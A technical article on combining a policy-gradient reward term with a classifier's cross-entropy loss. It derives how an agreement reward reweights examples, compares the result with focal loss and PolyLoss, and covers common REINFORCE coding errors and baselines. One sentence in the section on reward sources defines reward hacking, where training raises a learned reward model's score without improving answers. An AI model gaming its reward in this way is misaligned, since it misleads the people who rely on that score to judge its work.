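# Adding a Policy-Gradient Reward to a Classifier's Cross-Entropy Loss

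## Classifiers, cross-entropy loss and reward

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as marking an email as spam or not spam. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and engineers usually train them on examples that come with the correct answer, called the label. A loss function measures how bad the network's output is on each example, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower the loss. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. Some training schemes add a second term from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical score, the reward, after each one. The effect of this term on training depends a good deal on where the reward comes from.

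### From scores to a loss

A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes outputs three raw scores for each photograph, called logits, which can be any real numbers. Suppose one photograph shows a cat and the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three, which is 11.11 here.

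| Class | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability | Cross-entropy if this is the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.408 |
| Fox | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 2.408 |

The exponential in softmax makes every number positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Many other functions would do the same. In the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, Cho (2025) derives softmax as the choice that maximises the average logit plus the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

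The cross-entropy loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For the cat photograph, the loss is 0.408. If the same logits had come from a photograph of a fox, it would be 2.408. The loss falls to zero as p approaches 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

Most users care about a cruder measure, which is whether the answer is right. But the number of errors is a poor training signal because, as Cho explains, a tiny change to the parameters will almost never change it, so it doesn't show which way to move them. If the cat logit rises from 2 to 2.01, the prediction is still "cat" and the number of errors stays the same, but cross-entropy falls from 0.408 to 0.404.

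### The same network as a policy

The program ordinarily outputs the class with the highest probability. Suppose it instead samples a class according to the probabilities, answering "cat" on 66.5% of draws, "dog" on 24.5% and "fox" on 9%. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, depending on the input. The network is now a policy whose actions are labels, although the network itself hasn't changed. Zemel describes this version of the task for images of digits in *COMS 4995 Lecture 14*. The program takes an image, samples a digit, receives a reward of 1 if the digit is right and 0 if it is wrong, and stops.

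Reinforcement learning divides experience into episodes, and Jaeger and Geiger (2023), in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe supervised learning as the case in which every episode has length one. Longer episodes cause much of the difficulty in reinforcement learning. In chess, the reward arrives at the end of the game, and the algorithm has to work out which moves earned it. In driving, a network that has learned from expert drivers may drift away from the centre of the lane, into positions the experts were never in. Its next inputs are then unlike its training data, which leads to further errors. A classifier that answers "fox" to the cat photograph immediately receives a reward of 0, and its answer does not affect which photograph comes next.

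*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from this setting, which it calls cost-sensitive classification. Each answer has its own cost between 0 and 1, decisions have no effect on later inputs, and the training data include the cost of every answer, even those the policy would not have chosen. Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, concludes that three of the usual explanations for trouble in reinforcement learning do not apply to ordinary labelled data. There is no need to explore, it is clear which action earned the reward, and there is no noise from sampling actions because the training program can add up the outcomes over all the classes.

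### Expected reward and two kinds of accuracy

Write π(k | x) for the probability that the policy gives to class k on input x, and r(x, k) for the reward that follows. The expected reward on that input is

J = Σₖ π(k | x) r(x, k),

and over a dataset J is the average of this quantity. An agreement reward is 1 when the classifier's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. On the cat photograph it gives J = 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0 + 0.090 × 0 = 0.665, which is simply p. Rewards need not be all or nothing. A designer who regards "dog" as half right for a fox could set that reward to 0.5, and a fox photograph with the same logits would then have J = 0.090 + 0.5 × 0.245, or about 0.21.

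With an agreement reward, the average of p over a dataset is the expected accuracy, the share of examples a classifier would get right in the long run if it sampled its answers. People usually use "accuracy" to mean top-1 accuracy, the share of examples on which the most probable class is correct. The cat photograph counts as 1 towards top-1 accuracy and 0.665 towards expected accuracy.

One of these two can change while the other stays the same. Suppose there are four photographs, each with logits of 2, 1 and 0 in some order. The correct class has the highest logit on three of them and the middle logit on the fourth. Multiplying every logit by two or three keeps the order of the classes the same on every photograph, so no prediction changes.

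| Logits | Top-1 accuracy | Expected accuracy | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 75% | 56.0% | 0.658 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 75% | 67.9% | 0.643 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.801 |

Expected accuracy has risen by more than sixteen points, but the classifier is no better at telling cats from foxes. It has only become more confident, including on the photograph it gets wrong, where it now gives the wrong animal a probability of 95%. Osband calls this sharpening and for that reason puts top-1 accuracy first when reporting results. It also happens in real networks. In one experiment, Osband trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, using cross-entropy for most of the run and expected accuracy as the only objective for the last tenth. Compared with using cross-entropy throughout, this raised expected accuracy from 62.1% to 65.8% but lowered top-1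 accuracy from 67.4% to 66.7%. A claim that a reward term "improved accuracy" could therefore refer to either measure.

### The mixed loss

The mixed loss puts the two objectives into one number:

L = CE − λJ.

CE is the average cross-entropy, J is the expected reward, and the reward weight λ sets how much the reward counts relative to cross-entropy. The reward term has a minus sign because training minimizes L, and J should increase. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy training. With an agreement reward, J lies between 0 and 1, so the reward term changes the loss by at most λ, whereas the cross-entropy on a single example can be arbitrarily large.

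In the four-photograph example, λ affects which row of the table has the lowest loss. Cross-entropy alone is lowest for the middle row, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. At λ = 1, the mixed loss is 0.097, −0.037 and 0.076 for the three rows, so the middle row is still lowest. At λ = 5, the last row has the lowest mixed loss, although its network is the most overconfident and has the highest cross-entropy of the three. The switch happens at a λ of about 3.5.

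Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, observe that any supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task by mapping low losses to high rewards. They add that the reason for doing so is unclear, because the new problem is harder. Zemel remarks of the digit example that nobody would actually train a classifier that way. Both objections apply to a reward that replaces the supervised loss. The mixed loss keeps cross-entropy and adds a reward term, so the objections don't settle whether it is worth using, but they are a reason to require evidence that the added term helps.

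The reinforcement half of the formula goes back to Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which collected and extended results from reports and conference papers of 1986 to 1988. Williams aimed to maximise expected reward in networks whose outputs are partly random, mostly in tasks where the reward depends only on the latest input and output. The paper's algorithms, called REINFORCE, use sampled actions and their rewards to estimate the direction that raises expected reward. In preliminary studies on supervised tasks where the networks received only a reward, REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded, and it often needed a carefully chosen reward to succeed at all.

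Researchers later added a REINFORCE loss to a supervised loss instead of relying on reward alone. The two losses are easy to combine because both give gradients for the same parameters, and those gradients can be added. Williams had already pointed out that REINFORCE combines well with backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network.

### Where the reward comes from

J is always the expected reward, but it equals p only when the reward is agreement with the label. That is the simplest source of reward, and the one that duplicates information cross-entropy already uses.

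In other systems, the reward trains a hidden choice. Suppose the network first selects a region of the photograph to examine closely and then classifies it. The dataset labels the photograph "cat" but doesn't mark which region to examine, so cross-entropy has no target for that choice. The choice can instead be trained with a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. The idea goes back to Williams, who described networks that apply REINFORCE at every random unit, whether or not it is an output, and use backpropagation for the rest. The text that a language model writes before it gives a verdict is also a hidden choice.

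A designer may also care about a measure that exists only for a whole dataset. Mean average precision, a common score for object detectors, depends on how a model ranks its detections across many images, so one image's contribution can't be computed on its own. Jaeger and Geiger stress that reinforcement learning, too, requires an objective that splits into one value per example, so the designer still needs a substitute for the real measure. This per-example reward has to correlate strongly with the real measure, but it doesn't have to be differentiable.

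Finally, the reward can be the output of another model. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a language model's outputs. Since people can't rank every output during training, developers commonly train a second network to predict their judgements and use its score as the reward. That score is an estimate, so training may raise it without improving the answers, a failure known as reward hacking.

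### What a label reveals and what a reward reveals

Full supervision gives a learner the right answer, whereas a reward only tells it how good its chosen answer was. Barto and Dietterich illustrate the difference with a person walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The signal bars show how good reception is at the current spot, but not where it is best, or even which way to walk next. In the supervised version of the task, someone would point out the best spot.

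Some classification problems are like the phone search. In *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction*, Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari (2008) describe a website that chooses an advertisement for each query. If the user ignores it, the feedback does not show which advertisement the user would have clicked. *Contextual bandits with surrogate losses* (2018) places such problems in the larger family of contextual bandits, in which a learner receives an input, picks one action and observes only that action's loss.

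How much information is lost by using the reward instead of the label depends on the number of classes and on whether the policy happens to sample the right one. If it samples "cat" for the cat photograph and receives a 1, the reward fully identifies the label. If it samples "fox" and receives a 0, cat and dog both remain possible. With a thousand classes, a wrong answer would rule out one and leave 999. With two classes, no information would be lost, since a wrong answer identifies the right one.

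On a labelled dataset, the training program can compute the agreement reward for every class before it samples anything. If the label is "cat", then "cat" earns 1 and "dog" and "fox" earn 0. The reward contains no information that the label lacks, so any benefit from adding it has to come from how it changes the gradient.

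## What an agreement reward adds when the correct label is known

When the label is known, adding the expected agreement reward multiplies each example's cross-entropy update by a number between 1 and 1 + λ.

### The gradient of the mixed loss

With an agreement reward, every term of J except the correct label's is zero, so J = p on each example, and the gradient of J is the gradient of p. By the chain rule ∇log p = ∇p / p, and multiplying both sides by p gives

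∇J = ∇p = p ∇log p.

Cross-entropy is −log p, so its gradient is −∇log p. Putting both into L = CE − λJ gives

∇L = −∇log p − λp ∇log p = (1 + λp) ∇CE.

This derivation uses no sampling or approximation, and it holds for any network and any number of classes. For the cat photograph, where p is 0.665, a reward weight of 1 makes the update 1.665 times as large as under cross-entropy alone. If the correct label were fox instead, p would be 0.090 and the update would be only 1.09 times as large.

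### How much each example counts

The identity is easier to use in terms of the logit gap z, the log-odds of the correct label against all the other classes. To compute it, take the correct logit and subtract the logarithm of the sum of the other classes' exponentials. For the cat photograph that is 2 − log(*e*¹ + *e*⁰), or 0.687, and 1/(1 + *e*^−0.687) gives back the probability of 0.665. Osband writes both gradients as multiples of the gradient of z, and the mixed loss follows by adding them:

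−∇CE = (1 − p) ∇z

∇J = p(1 − p) ∇z

−∇L = (1 − p)(1 + λp) ∇z

The factor in front of ∇z is the example's weight, meaning how hard the update pushes to widen that example's logit gap.

| p | Reward alone | λ = 0 (cross-entropy) | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1.089 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Under cross-entropy, the example at 0.01 counts almost ten times as much as the one at 0.9. The reward alone reverses the order, with the example at 0.9 counting about nine times as much. At λ = 10, the two count nearly equally, and the example at 0.5 counts about three times as much as either.

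To find where the weight is largest, expand it to 1 + (λ − 1)p − λp². Its slope in p is λ − 1 − 2λp. As long as λ is at most 1, the slope is never positive for p between 0 and 1, so the hardest examples still count most, as they do under cross-entropy. Once λ exceeds 1, the peak moves to

p = (λ − 1)/(2λ),

which is 0.25 at λ = 2 and 0.45 at λ = 10. It approaches 0.5 as λ grows but never reaches it. This agrees with a more general result. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, show that any loss f(p) gives an example the weight −f′(p)p(1 − p), and that for a convex loss the peak lies at or below 0.5. The mixed loss is convex in p for every positive λ, because −log p is convex and −λp is a straight line. So no reward weight, however large, will make the classifier's most confident correct answers count the most.

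A positive λ also raises every weight in the table, even that of the example at 0.01, whose share of the total falls. Part of the reward term's effect is therefore a larger step. Comparing the mixed loss with cross-entropy at a single learning rate changes both the step size and the relative weighting of examples, although optimizers such as Adam, which rescale updates by the recent size of the gradients, remove much of the difference in overall scale.

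Cross-entropy training doesn't sample answers, and its weight on the logit gap is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that cross-entropy leads to excessively large gradients. It rewrites cross-entropy as a policy gradient in which the policy samples an answer and receives a reward of 1/p if the answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a reward of 100, but the policy samples it only once in a hundred draws on average, so the two factors cancel. The case for reducing the weight of unlikely answers needs other support, such as experimental results.

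### Why the reward only redistributes effort

The previous section noted that an agreement reward contains no information that the label lacks. With the gradients written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The label fixes the reward of every possible answer.
2. The expected reward therefore depends on the network's output only through p, and so does cross-entropy.
3. On any one example, then, an update that raises the reward and an update that lowers cross-entropy point in the same direction, that of ∇z.
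4. The training program adds these vectors up over a batch of examples and moves the parameters along the total.

The reward term can therefore change how much each example contributes to the total gradient, and the length of that total, but it can't change the direction of any single example's gradient. This depends mainly on the first premise, that only the correct label earns reward. If "dog" earned half credit for a fox, the gradient of J would include a term for the probability of "dog", and the reward and cross-entropy terms would generally move the parameters in different directions.

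For the cat photograph, the gradient of log p moves the logits for cat, dog and fox in the proportions +0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. The gradient of p moves them in the proportions +0.223, −0.163 and −0.060, which are the same values multiplied by 0.665. If this photograph is the only example in the batch, the reward can't shift emphasis between examples, so it only makes the step larger. With plain gradient descent, λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step would be identical to a cross-entropy step with a learning rate of 0.1665.

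With two photographs, adding the reward can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a parameter controls how strongly the network treats pointed ears as evidence of a cat. The batch contains a cat with pointed ears, at p = 0.5, and a fox with pointed ears, which the network mistakes for a cat, at p = 0.01. Raising the parameter widens the cat's logit gap and narrows the fox's by the same amount. Under cross-entropy alone, the cat pushes the parameter up with a weight of 0.50 and the fox pushes it down with a weight of 0.99, so it goes down. At λ = 10 the weights are 3.00 and 1.089, so it goes up. The direction changes at a λ of about 2.04 because the two losses weight the photographs differently, although they use the same labels.

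Redistribution of this kind can have large effects. Li and colleagues tested it in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a language model further on given answers. Predicting each token, or piece of text, in an answer is a classification with a known label. They compared the usual loss, −log p, with −p, whose gradient is the exact policy gradient for an agreement reward on each token. After training on worked mathematics solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7% on five mathematics benchmarks with −log p and 36.5% with −p.

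They also tested a version of cross-entropy that uses no reward and ignores every token with a probability below 0.2. It reached 38.2%, and on three other models it came within a point of −p. This is good evidence that the gain came from giving less weight to unlikely tokens, not from reinforcement learning as such.

The effect also depends on how probable the correct tokens are before fine-tuning. The same 7B model initially gave them an average probability of 0.81 in the mathematics data. In a medical dataset the average was about 0.5, and Li and colleagues found almost no difference between the two losses. Cross-entropy did better on puzzles made of letters drawn in text characters, where the average was about 0.01. These experiments replaced cross-entropy with the reward, so they show the extreme case of the mixed loss. At a moderate λ, unlikely tokens keep their full cross-entropy weight,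 and only their share of the total weight falls.

### Is policy gradient just supervised learning?

Since the two updates are so similar, it is tempting to call them the same thing. Benhamou (2019), in *Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning and supervised learning*, claims to prove that policy-gradient methods can be cast as supervised learning with rewards in place of the true labels. The argument lines up two formulas. Cross-entropy averages Y log Ŷ, where Y is the label and Ŷ is the network's probability. REINFORCE averages R log π(a), where a is a sampled action and R is the reward. If R takes the place of Y, and π(a) the place of Ŷ, one formula becomes the other. (Both need a minus sign to serve as losses, which the paper leaves out.)

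This correctly describes how to compute one update. Once a program has sampled answers and recorded their rewards, it can pass them to ordinary cross-entropy code, with each reward as the weight on its answer, and obtain the REINFORCE gradient. But the reward differs from a label because it provides a gradient only when the policy samples the right answer. On the cat photograph, the policy answers "cat" in 66.5% of draws, and each of those draws contributes the full cross-entropy gradient for "cat". The other draws earn 0 and contribute nothing. The average is therefore p = 0.665 times the cross-entropy gradient, which is the identity derived above, with p as the probability of sampling the right answer. For a photograph at p = 0.01, an average of 99 draws in 100 contribute nothing, whereas supervised training uses the label every time.

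Benhamou adds that the analogy holds as long as actions have little or no influence on the environment. A classifier fully meets this condition, yet the factor p remains, so the condition is not enough to make the two methods the same. The paper's experiment can't settle whether they are the same either. In it, a network learns to trade Facebook shares, on the assumption that its trades don't move the price. The reported return is very high for the risk taken, but Benhamou points out that the shares had risen so much that the best strategy was to buy and hold. The conference version, *Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement and supervised learning*, by Benhamou and Saltiel, uses "emphasize" where the earlier paper used "prove", and calls the condition on the environment something of a limitation.

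A reward can also be negative, and then −R log π(a) has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the probability of the action approaches zero. The policy generates its own training data, so the data change as the policy changes. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) lists this as one of the main distinctions between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. It also describes a paradox: a reinforcement learning problem with an optimal policy has a supervised equivalent, but constructing one is almost impossible without already knowing an optimal policy. In labelled classification an optimal policy is already known, because always answering with the label is optimal.

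*Rewards as Labels* (2026) makes a narrower claim that avoids most of these problems. Its method samples a group of answers to one prompt, uses each answer's 0/1 reward to label it good or bad, and trains the network to tell the two sets apart. Each label applies to a particular sampled answer, so the method doesn't rely on the label to give the network the right answer to the prompt.

Jaeger and Geiger make a related mistake in their tutorial. They start from the exact policy gradient for accuracy, which is the average of ∇p over the dataset. They then replace p with log p, arguing that the logarithm is monotonic and so doesn't move the global optimum, which gives cross-entropy. This reasoning is sound for a single example. It also works for a whole dataset if the network can reach p = 1 on every example, because that maximizes both objectives. It fails when raising p on some examples lowers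 it on others, because taking the logarithm of each term in a sum can move the sum's maximum.

Suppose ten photographs look identical to the network, and annotators labelled seven of them "dog" and three "fox". Let q be the probability that the network gives to "dog", and 1 − q the probability it gives to "fox". The sum of the probabilities of the correct labels is 7q + 3(1 − q), which is largest at q = 1. The sum of their logarithms is 7 log q + 3 log(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.7. Accuracy is still a reasonable motivation for cross-entropy, as Jaeger and Geiger say, but the two objectives have different optima here. Even where the optima agree, the updates differ by the factor p.

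The exact relation between the two objectives is a series:

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k independently sampled answers are all wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this expansion to show that maximizing expected reward minimizes only the first term. The later terms make up more of the total when p is small. At p = 0.9 the first term is 0.1 out of a total of 0.105, but at p = 0.01 it is 0.99 out of 4.6. The mixed loss keeps every term and multiplies the first by 1 + λ, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training.

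### Focal loss and class weights

Cross-entropy can also be reweighted without a reward, most simply with a fixed class weight. If foxes are rare, an engineer might multiply the loss on every fox by 3. This triples the update for a fox at p = 0.01 and for a fox at p = 0.9, so the balance between hard and easy foxes stays the same. The mixed loss instead weights each example according to p, whatever its class. If the network tends to give foxes low probabilities, a large λ will reduce their share of the total update, while the class weight is meant to increase it.

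Focal loss, like the mixed loss, depends on p. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for detectors that check about 100,000 candidate locations in each image, nearly all of which contain only background. The network soon classifies most of these correctly, but their small losses add up and swamp the few that come from real objects. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as p rises:

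FL = −(1 − p)^γ log p.

With γ = 2, the setting that worked best for Lin and colleagues, an example at p = 0.9 has a loss 100 times lower than under cross-entropy. Its gradient is only about 35 times lower, because the factor (1 − p)^γ also changes with p. From the derivative they give, the weight on the logit gap is (1 − p)^γ (1 − p − γp log p). The next table shows how many times larger or smaller each method makes the cross-entropy update.

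| p | Class weight of 3 | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Mixed loss, λ = 1 | Mixed loss, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 10 |

Focal loss thus moves effort towards hard examples, while the mixed loss moves it towards examples the network already gets partly or mostly right. Wu and colleagues note the same contrast between focal loss and their own method, which multiplies the cross-entropy loss by p. They justify favoring easier examples by saying that large language models suffer more from overfitting and memorization than from underfitting. Their method has to treat the multiplier p as a constant when computing the gradient. If it didn't, the update would lower the probability of the correct answer whenever p was below about 0.37.

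Which direction helps depends on the task. On COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, Lin and colleagues reached an average precision of 30.2 with equal class weights, 31.1 with the best fixed class weight and 34.0 with focal loss. But on ImageNet classification with a ResNet-50, Osband found that focal loss had lower expected and top-1 accuracy than cross-entropy at all three values of γ tested.

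The mixed loss has had a similar trial under another name. Leng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *PolyLoss*, started from the series above and asked whether its coefficients were the best ones for training. Their simplest variant, Poly-1, changes only the first:

Poly-1 = −log p + ε(1 − p).

Apart from the constant ε, this is the mixed loss with an agreement reward and λ = ε. Its derivation uses no reinforcement learning, which fits the argument that the reward only reweights examples. On ImageNet-21K, which has nearly 22,000 classes, ε = 2 raised a large network's accuracy from 45.8% to 46.4%, and ε = −1 lowered it by 0.9 points.

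On COCO, by contrast, the best value was −1, the lowest that Leng and colleagues allowed, and it raised the detector's average recall from 47.2 to 49.7. A negative λ penalizes expected accuracy, and at −1 the weight on each example becomes (1 − p)², which favours hard examples much as focal loss does. Both datasets have very uneven class sizes, so imbalance alone can't explain the difference. Leng and colleagues' explanation is that the probabilities on ImageNet-21K were too low and a positive ε raised them, whereas the COCO detector was already overconfident.

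## Estimating the reward gradient by sampling, and common coding errors

The exact policy gradient can be computed without random sampling, but most reinforcement learning code estimates it from sampled answers. A programmer adding a reward term to a classifier may well start from such code. On labelled data, a correct estimate equals the exact gradient on average but is noisier. Small coding mistakes can make the reward term have no effect or lower the probability of the label.

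### REINFORCE for a softmax classifier

Shorten π(k | x) to πₖ and r(x, k) to rₖ, so that J = Σₖ πₖ rₖ on one input. The rewards don't depend on the network's parameters, so only the probabilities have a gradient:

∇J = Σₖ rₖ ∇πₖ = Σₖ πₖ rₖ ∇log πₖ.

The second step is the identity ∇p = p ∇log p again, applied to every class. It turns the sum into an average, in which the quantity rₖ ∇log πₖ counts in proportion to the chance of sampling class k. A program can therefore sample one class, a, from the policy and use

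ĝ = r(a) ∇log π(a).

This is the REINFORCE estimator, and it is unbiased. Class k is drawn with probability πₖ and contributes rₖ ∇log πₖ, so the average over possible draws is Σₖ πₖ rₖ ∇log πₖ, which is ∇J. The proof requires the class to be drawn from the network's current probabilities. It doesn't require a derivative of the reward, as the tutorial *Policy Gradient Estimation* stresses, so any program that returns a number can supply the reward.

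With softmax, the derivative of log π(a) is 1 − πₐ for the logit of the sampled class and −πₖ for the logit of any other class k. Automatic differentiation handles this, and one training step on the mixed loss looks like this:

```
input: B examples x with labels y, reward weight λ, baseline b

1   logp ← log_softmax(network(x))
2   CE   ← −mean(logp[y])
3   with gradient tracking off:
4       a ← one class per example, sampled from exp(logp)
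5       R ← 1 where a = y, otherwise 0
6       U ← R − b
7   PG   ← −mean(U × logp[a])
8   loss ← CE + λ × PG
9   backpropagate the loss and update the parameters
```

Here logp[y] is the log-probability of the correct label and logp[a] is that of the sampled class. The baseline b can be zero for now. Line 7 has a minus sign because, as PyTorch's *Probability distributions* documentation explains, optimizers use gradient descent while the REINFORCE rule assumes gradient ascent. The forum question *Understanding REINFORCE implementation* gives the loss as reward times log-probability, without the minus sign. In the mixed loss, omitting the sign would turn λ into −λ and penalize correct answers.

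Line 7 computes a value that has the right gradient but isn't an estimate of −J. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a page of annotated policy-gradient code, warns that such a "loss" doesn't measure performance and that a drop in its value doesn't show that the policy is improving. With an agreement reward and no baseline, its average on one example is −p log p. This increases from 0.046 at p = 0.01 to a peak of 0.368 at p = 0.37, so for much of training the printed value rises as the classifier improves. Average p and top-1 accuracy are better measures of progress.

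### How noisy the estimate is

With p = 0.01 and no baseline, the policy samples the correct class in one draw out of 100 on average. The gradient estimate for the correct logit is 1 − p = 0.99 in that draw and zero in the other 99. The mean is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, which equals the exact gradient, but the standard deviation is 0.99 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.099, ten times the mean.

Averaging over more draws reduces the noise slowly. It takes 99 draws to bring the standard deviation down to the size of the mean, and 9,900 to bring it down to a tenth of the mean. A set of 100 draws contains no correct answer about 37% of the time. The program could have computed the mean, 0.0099, without sampling, as p(1 − p) from the softmax output it already had.

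The noise matters more in the mixed loss as λ grows. Cross-entropy pushes the correct logit of this example up by 0.99 at every step. At λ = 1, the sampled reward adds 0.0099 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.099, which is tolerable. At λ = 10, it adds 0.099 on average with a standard deviation of 0.985, so the noise is about as large as the cross-entropy gradient.

Sampling is wasteful for an ordinary labelled classifier. With gradient tracking on, PG ← −mean(exp(logp[y])) can replace lines 3 to 7 and gives the exact policy gradient for an agreement reward. For other rewards, the program sums exp(logp[k]) × r[k] over the classes. Sampling makes sense when the reward is known only for the answer given, or when there are too many possible answers to sum over, as with whole sentences. *Policy Gradient Estimation* trains an image classifier by sampling as an illustration, but recommends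 cross-entropy for real labelled data because it should learn faster and end up more accurate.

### Baselines and negative advantages

The usual remedy for noise is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, which leaves the advantage, U = R − b. The baseline may depend on the input but not on the sampled class. Its effect on the average gradient is

−b Σₖ πₖ ∇log πₖ = −b Σₖ ∇πₖ = −b ∇(Σₖ πₖ) = 0,

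because the probabilities always sum to 1, and a constant has no gradient.

The baseline b does change the noise. A correct sample now contributes (1 − b)(1 − p) to the correct logit, and a wrong sample contributes bp. These differ by 1 − p − b, so the standard deviation is |1 − p − b| √(p(1 − p)). In an exercise in the notebook *Tutorial: Policy Gradient*, the reader adds 10 to every reward, which is the same as using a baseline of −10.

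| Baseline | Standard deviation at p = 0.01 (mean 0.0099) | Standard deviation at p = 0.9 (mean 0.09) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.09 | 3.03 |
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.12 |
| Expected reward, p | 0.098 | 0.24 |

Adding 10 to the reward leaves the average update unchanged but makes the estimate about eleven times noisier at p = 0.01 and a hundred times noisier at p = 0.9. The last row uses the expected reward as the baseline, which is the standard choice. It hardly helps at p = 0.01, where the difficulty is that correct draws are rare, and it makes the noise eight times worse at p = 0.9. Cho derives this baseline by minimizing an upper bound on the variance. The baseline that minimizes the variance itself weights each reward by the squared length of its gradient, and a confident classifier's wrong answers have much longer gradients than its right ones. With two classes, this optimal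 baseline is b = 1 − p, which removes the noise completely. But a program that has the value of p needed to set it could use the exact gradient instead.

The table covers only the correct logit. A positive baseline also gives wrong samples a negative advantage, so they now produce updates too. Suppose the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox shows a fox, the baseline is 0.5, and the policy samples "dog". The update lowers the dog logit by 0.378 and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the cat logit rises by 0.333 and the fox logit by only 0.045, even though "cat" is also wrong.

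These mistakes cancel over many draws. Mei and Osband (2026) show in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that, under exact gradients, each logit moves by its probability times its advantage over the expected reward. With an agreement reward, every wrong class has an advantage of −p, so every wrong logit falls on average.

Partial credit removes that guarantee. If "dog" earns 0.5 on a fox photograph and the network gives dog 0.90, cat 0.09 and fox 0.01, the expected reward is 0.46, so "dog" has a positive advantage of 0.04. Its logit rises by 0.036 while the fox logit rises by only 0.0054, and the network gives the wrong animal even more probability. This happens because "cat" earns nothing, which brings the expected reward below 0.5. Mei and Osband call the effect self-trapping. In their example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary policy gradient took over 7,000 iterations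 to escape a bad start. Cross-entropy prevents this in the mixed loss at moderate weights, since it pushes the dog logit down by 0.90, and the reward term would need a λ of 25 to cancel that.

### The MNIST test in *Delightful Policy Gradient*

Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to separate two sources of trouble with sampled rewards, noise and the direction of the gradient itself. The learner sees an image, samples a digit and finds out only whether it was right.

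Osband's modified estimator multiplies each REINFORCE term by a gate between 0 and 1, equal to σ(U × surprisal), where the surprisal is −log π(a) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). For a sampled digit with a probability of 0.01 and a baseline of 0.5, the gate is 0.91 if the digit is right and 0.09 if it is wrong. The gate therefore reduces the update from this unlikely wrong answer to 9% of its original size. Likely answers get a gate near 0.5 whether they are right or wrong.

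The network had two layers and trained on batches of 100 images for 10,000 steps, with results averaged over 100 runs. Osband tried four baselines: zero, a constant 0.5, the reward expected from the network's own probabilities, and the true probability of the correct label, which a real learner wouldn't have. Osband also varied the number of digits sampled per image, and compared the updates with two reference gradients computed from the hidden labels: the exact policy gradient, Σ p ∇log p over the batch, and the cross-entropy gradient, Σ ∇log p.

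The gated estimator closed roughly half the gap in classification error between ordinary REINFORCE and supervised cross-entropy. With more samples per image, REINFORCE's error rate fell towards that of the exact policy gradient but could not go below it. The gated estimator achieved a lower error rate than the exact policy gradient with every baseline, and with the expected-reward baseline it matched the exact gradient's error rate using a single sample per image. Noise reduction alone can't explain the lower error, because the exact policy gradient has no sampling noise.

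Measuring the angles between gradients shows that the gate both reduces noise and changes the direction of the update. At one sample per image, the gated updates lay closer to the exact policy gradient than REINFORCE updates did, but this advantage shrank at 100 samples, which indicates that it came from reduced noise. Osband also analyses this noise reduction in an idealised problem with 100 classes, one image and a correct label at p = 0.5, where the gate leaves only 4% of REINFORCE's misalignment. The gated updates also lay closer to the cross-entropy gradient, and because this advantage remained at 100 samples, it reflects a change of direction.

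The direction changes because the estimator gives different images different weights. With no baseline, the policy gradient multiplies an image's cross-entropy gradient by p, and the gate changes this multiplier to p/(1 + p) on average. With the gate, an image at p = 0.9 gets about 48 times the multiplier of an image at p = 0.01, down from 90 times without it. Cross-entropy multiplies both by 1. The gate therefore brings the weighting closer to that of cross-entropy, which still did best in the experiment.

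This gate is useful to a learner without labels. In the mixed loss, it would change the multiplier on each example from 1 + λp to 1 + λp/(1 + p), but lowering λ has much the same effect without sampling. At p = 0.9, for example, the multiplier is 1.47 with the gate at λ = 1 and 1.45 without it at λ = 0.5.

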